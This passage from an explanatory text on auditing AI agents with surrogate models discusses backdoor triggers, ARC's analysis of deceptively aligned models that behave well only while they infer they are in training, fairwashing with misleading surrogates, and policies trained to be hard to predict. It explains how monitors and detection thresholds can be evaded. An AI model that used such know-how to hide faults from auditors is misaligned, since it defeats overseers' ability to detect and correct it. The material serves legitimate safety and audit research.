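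Kaneko's result does not contradict the theorem about obfuscated circuits, which assumes the attacker writes the function directly. The result helps an auditor mainly after an incident. If several robots have stopped at yellow stickers, the engineer can collect examples with and without stickers and train a model to recognise the trigger. Before any incident, the engineer has no labelled triggers, and Kaneko's result does not provide them.

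### Doubts about deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system could behave cooperatively when there are signs that it is in training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. Deceptive alignment involves no attacker, so ordinary training takes the attacker's place. The original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, and the trigger corresponds to an input that leads the deceptive model to infer that training is over.

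Training would probably correct a deceptive model that often differed from the cooperative one on training inputs. So it seems reasonable at first to expect ε to be small compared with 1/d, which is when voting works.

But ARC doubts that the voting method would transfer. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, so it is not random. The method uses copies learned from samples that probably miss the trigger. If ordinary training made the first model deceptive, training copies from scratch could make them deceptive too, and they would then vote for the bad behaviour. Other methods that favour "normal" functions have a similar weakness, because they might favour general-purpose strategic reasoning.

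The copied-fault problem is more serious here, because a full-size copy might acquire a fault that does not appear in its training data. Readable surrogates are less exposed to this, since a tree with a few dozen leaves can hardly reason about whether it is in training. They are also too simple for the theorem to apply.

Obfuscation is a concern here as well. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the cryptographic construction, but trained networks are already hard to understand. However, developers can observe the whole training process, unlike the defender in the game. With obfuscated circuits, the attacker's key would make detection easy, and ARC suggests that training records could similarly help expose a deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues are also more optimistic about mechanistic tests, which might identify the process by which a model detects that it is no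 longer in training.

### When the surrogate itself is misleading

So far the surrogate has been an honest attempt to copy the agent, but an auditor may receive one from a company that wants its model to look good. *Fairwashing* (2019) named one version of this, in which someone explains an unfair model with a much fairer surrogate that still matches most of its decisions.

A surrogate can hide much of the disparity in a model's decisions while disagreeing with the model in only a few cases. Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that rejects 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the rejected women matches the model in 95% of cases, but its gap is only 10 points.

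Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how much fidelity such a surrogate must lose. They trained four types of model on each of four datasets and used four measures of unfairness. The table shows the fidelity of logistic regressions that had less than half the original model's unfairness.

| Dataset | What the models predict | Groups compared | Fidelity above |
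|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Income over $50,000 | Women and men | 92% |
| Marketing | Subscription to a bank deposit | Ages 30–60 and others | 96% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | African-American and Caucasian people | 81% |
| Default Credit | Failure to repay credit-card debt | Women and men | 90% |

The fairer surrogates had only slightly lower fidelity than those fitted without a fairness constraint, so a surrogate can have high fidelity and still be misleading. Testing the surrogate on new people does not expose the problem either, because fidelity and apparent fairness were similar for people whose data was not used to fit it. The surrogates could also match models they were not fitted to. One that matched a neural network in 95% of cases matched three other types of model in 93% to 95%.

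The same thing can happen with a safety property. Tree B predicted that the robot would drive on in every state with a pedestrian ahead, but the robot stopped. Because these made up only 5% of states, the tree's fidelity was still 95%. If instead the robot drove on and the tree predicted that it would stop, the fidelity would be the same, but anyone who read the tree's rules would wrongly conclude that the robot stops for pedestrians. A surrogate that is wrong in a share q of all states can be wrong in up to q/g of the states in a group that makes up a share g of them. To ensure that the tree is wrong in at most 10% of pedestrian states, the auditor would need an overall fidelity of at least 99.5%, or a separate fidelity figure for those states.

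### Examining every surrogate that fits

Aïvodji and colleagues propose looking at all high-fidelity surrogates instead of one. For a chosen level of fidelity, an optimisation method searches for the least and most unfair surrogates. If even the fairest surrogate is about as unfair as the model, nobody can use a high-fidelity surrogate to hide much of the model's unfairness. If the range is wide, a single surrogate is weak evidence of how fair the model is. Aïvodji and colleagues found a wider range for Adult Income than for COMPAS, and they also found it easier to build fair-looking surrogates for Adult Income.

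For the delivery robot, the auditor could replace unfairness with the share of pedestrian states in which a tree drives on. If pedestrians appear in 5% of states, the trees with at least 95% fidelity include some that always stop for them and some that never do, so the auditor can't infer from a tree's fidelity how the robot treats pedestrians. Adding more pedestrian states to the comparison narrows the range. However, the search covers only properties the auditor thinks to check, so a search about pedestrians won't reveal whether the robot responds to yellow stickers.

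Another approach is to compare the mismatches between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that whether a surrogate preserves a model's unfairness depends more on differences in fidelity between groups than on overall fidelity. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues used such differences to build a detector called FRAUD-Detect. For each of two groups, it calculates how often the surrogate approves people the model approved and how often it approves people the model rejected. It flags the surrogate if the divergence between the two groups' figures exceeds a threshold.

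In the lending example, the surrogate approves 91.7% of the men the model approved and none of the men the model rejected. For women, the figures are 100% and 8.3%. The surrogate's only errors are therefore rejecting men the model approved and approving women the model rejected, which would be an odd result for an honest approximation.

Even an honestly built surrogate usually understates unfairness, as Shamsabadi and colleagues prove. If it approves 95% of the people the model approved and 5% of those the model rejected, in both groups, its gap in approval rates between the groups is 95% − 5% = 90% of the model's. A gap of 20 points then appears as 18. The detection threshold has to be high enough to allow such innocent differences, and an informed company can exploit this. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, a threshold of 0.2 allowed a high-fidelity surrogate with no gap. With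 a threshold of 0.1, the lowest gap that escaped detection was 10.7 points.

An auditor can adapt this check by grouping disagreements by type of state and by direction. Fifty scattered mismatches, split evenly between extra stops and missed stops, look like approximation error. If the tree stops for pedestrians and the robot does not in all fifty cases, the surrogate seems to be hiding a fault. It is also safer for auditors to fit their own surrogates on states they choose, because this removes the company's influence over the surrogate. A general limitation remains, which Popoola and Sheppard (2026) consider structural in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*: explanations fitted to a model after training cannot certify that its reasoning is fair.

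### Policies trained to be easy or hard to predict

A company could also leave the surrogate alone and change the agent. In *SARL*, Shymanski and Sen (2026) tested whether training can affect how well a surrogate predicts a policy. Their agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal. An observer fits a decision tree, at most four questions deep, to the agent's moves and tries to block the square it expects the agent to enter next. Part of the agent's reward depends on the tree's accuracy, with a positive weight to make the agent predictable or a negative weight to make it unpredictable.

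After training, Shymanski and Sen tested each agent for 1,000 episodes against an observer that refitted its tree every ten episodes on at most the 500 most recent moves. The table gives averages over five training runs for the last 100 episodes of training and the last 100 of testing.

| Weight on predictability | Tree's accuracy, training | Tree's accuracy, testing | Goals reached, training | Goals reached, testing |
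|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 41.9% | 77.0% | 56.6% | 12.6% |
| −0.8 | 42.8% | 76.9% | 94.0% | 21.2% |
| −0.5 | 46.8% | 70.3% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| 0 | 46.2% | 80.6% | 98.8% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 45.6% | 72.7% | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| 0.8 | 45.5% | 78.3% | 45.0% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 45.5% | 83.9% | 6.6% | 0.8% |

A strong penalty for predictability lowered the tree's accuracy by only three or four percentage points during training. The tree predicted every agent much better in testing, including those with the strongest penalty. Agents with a weight of 1 were the most predictable, but predictability did not otherwise follow the weight. Agents with a weight of 0.5, for example, were harder to predict than those with no reward for predictability. Accuracy varied so much between runs that most of these differences could be due to chance.

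Refitting probably helped the observer, but the experiment does not show by how much. The agents sometimes explored with random moves during training but never during testing, which by itself makes them easier to predict in testing. Shymanski and Sen also point out that they have no baseline for how accuracy would rise against an arbitrary fixed policy. The failures at weights of −1 and 1 are partly an artefact, since those agents received no reward for reaching the goal.

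These results are mildly reassuring about evasion in one small grid world. But after all the refitting, the tree still mispredicted 16% to 30% of moves, and a rare fault could easily be among them. Shymanski and Sen also found that the agent's losses did not rise in proportion to the tree's accuracy. They suggest that it matters more whether the tree is right at decisive points, such as a narrow passage near the goal.

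Refitting has a drawback for an auditor that it did not have for this observer, who only wanted to predict the next move. A tree that keeps learning from recent behaviour will also learn a fault that starts to appear regularly, and the disagreement will fade. The auditor should therefore keep the old trees and compare the robot with them too. If the latest tree agrees with the robot but last month's does not, the robot's behaviour or its surroundings have changed.

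Keeping at least one surrogate out of training is also important. Developers who retrain an agent until its disagreement with a surrogate no longer raises the alarm are rewarding it for agreeing with that surrogate, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. Retraining may remove the fault, or it may leave the fault only in states where the surrogate does not disagree. A surrogate of a different form, fitted to separate records and never used to select or train the agent, gives the auditor a better chance of telling which happened.
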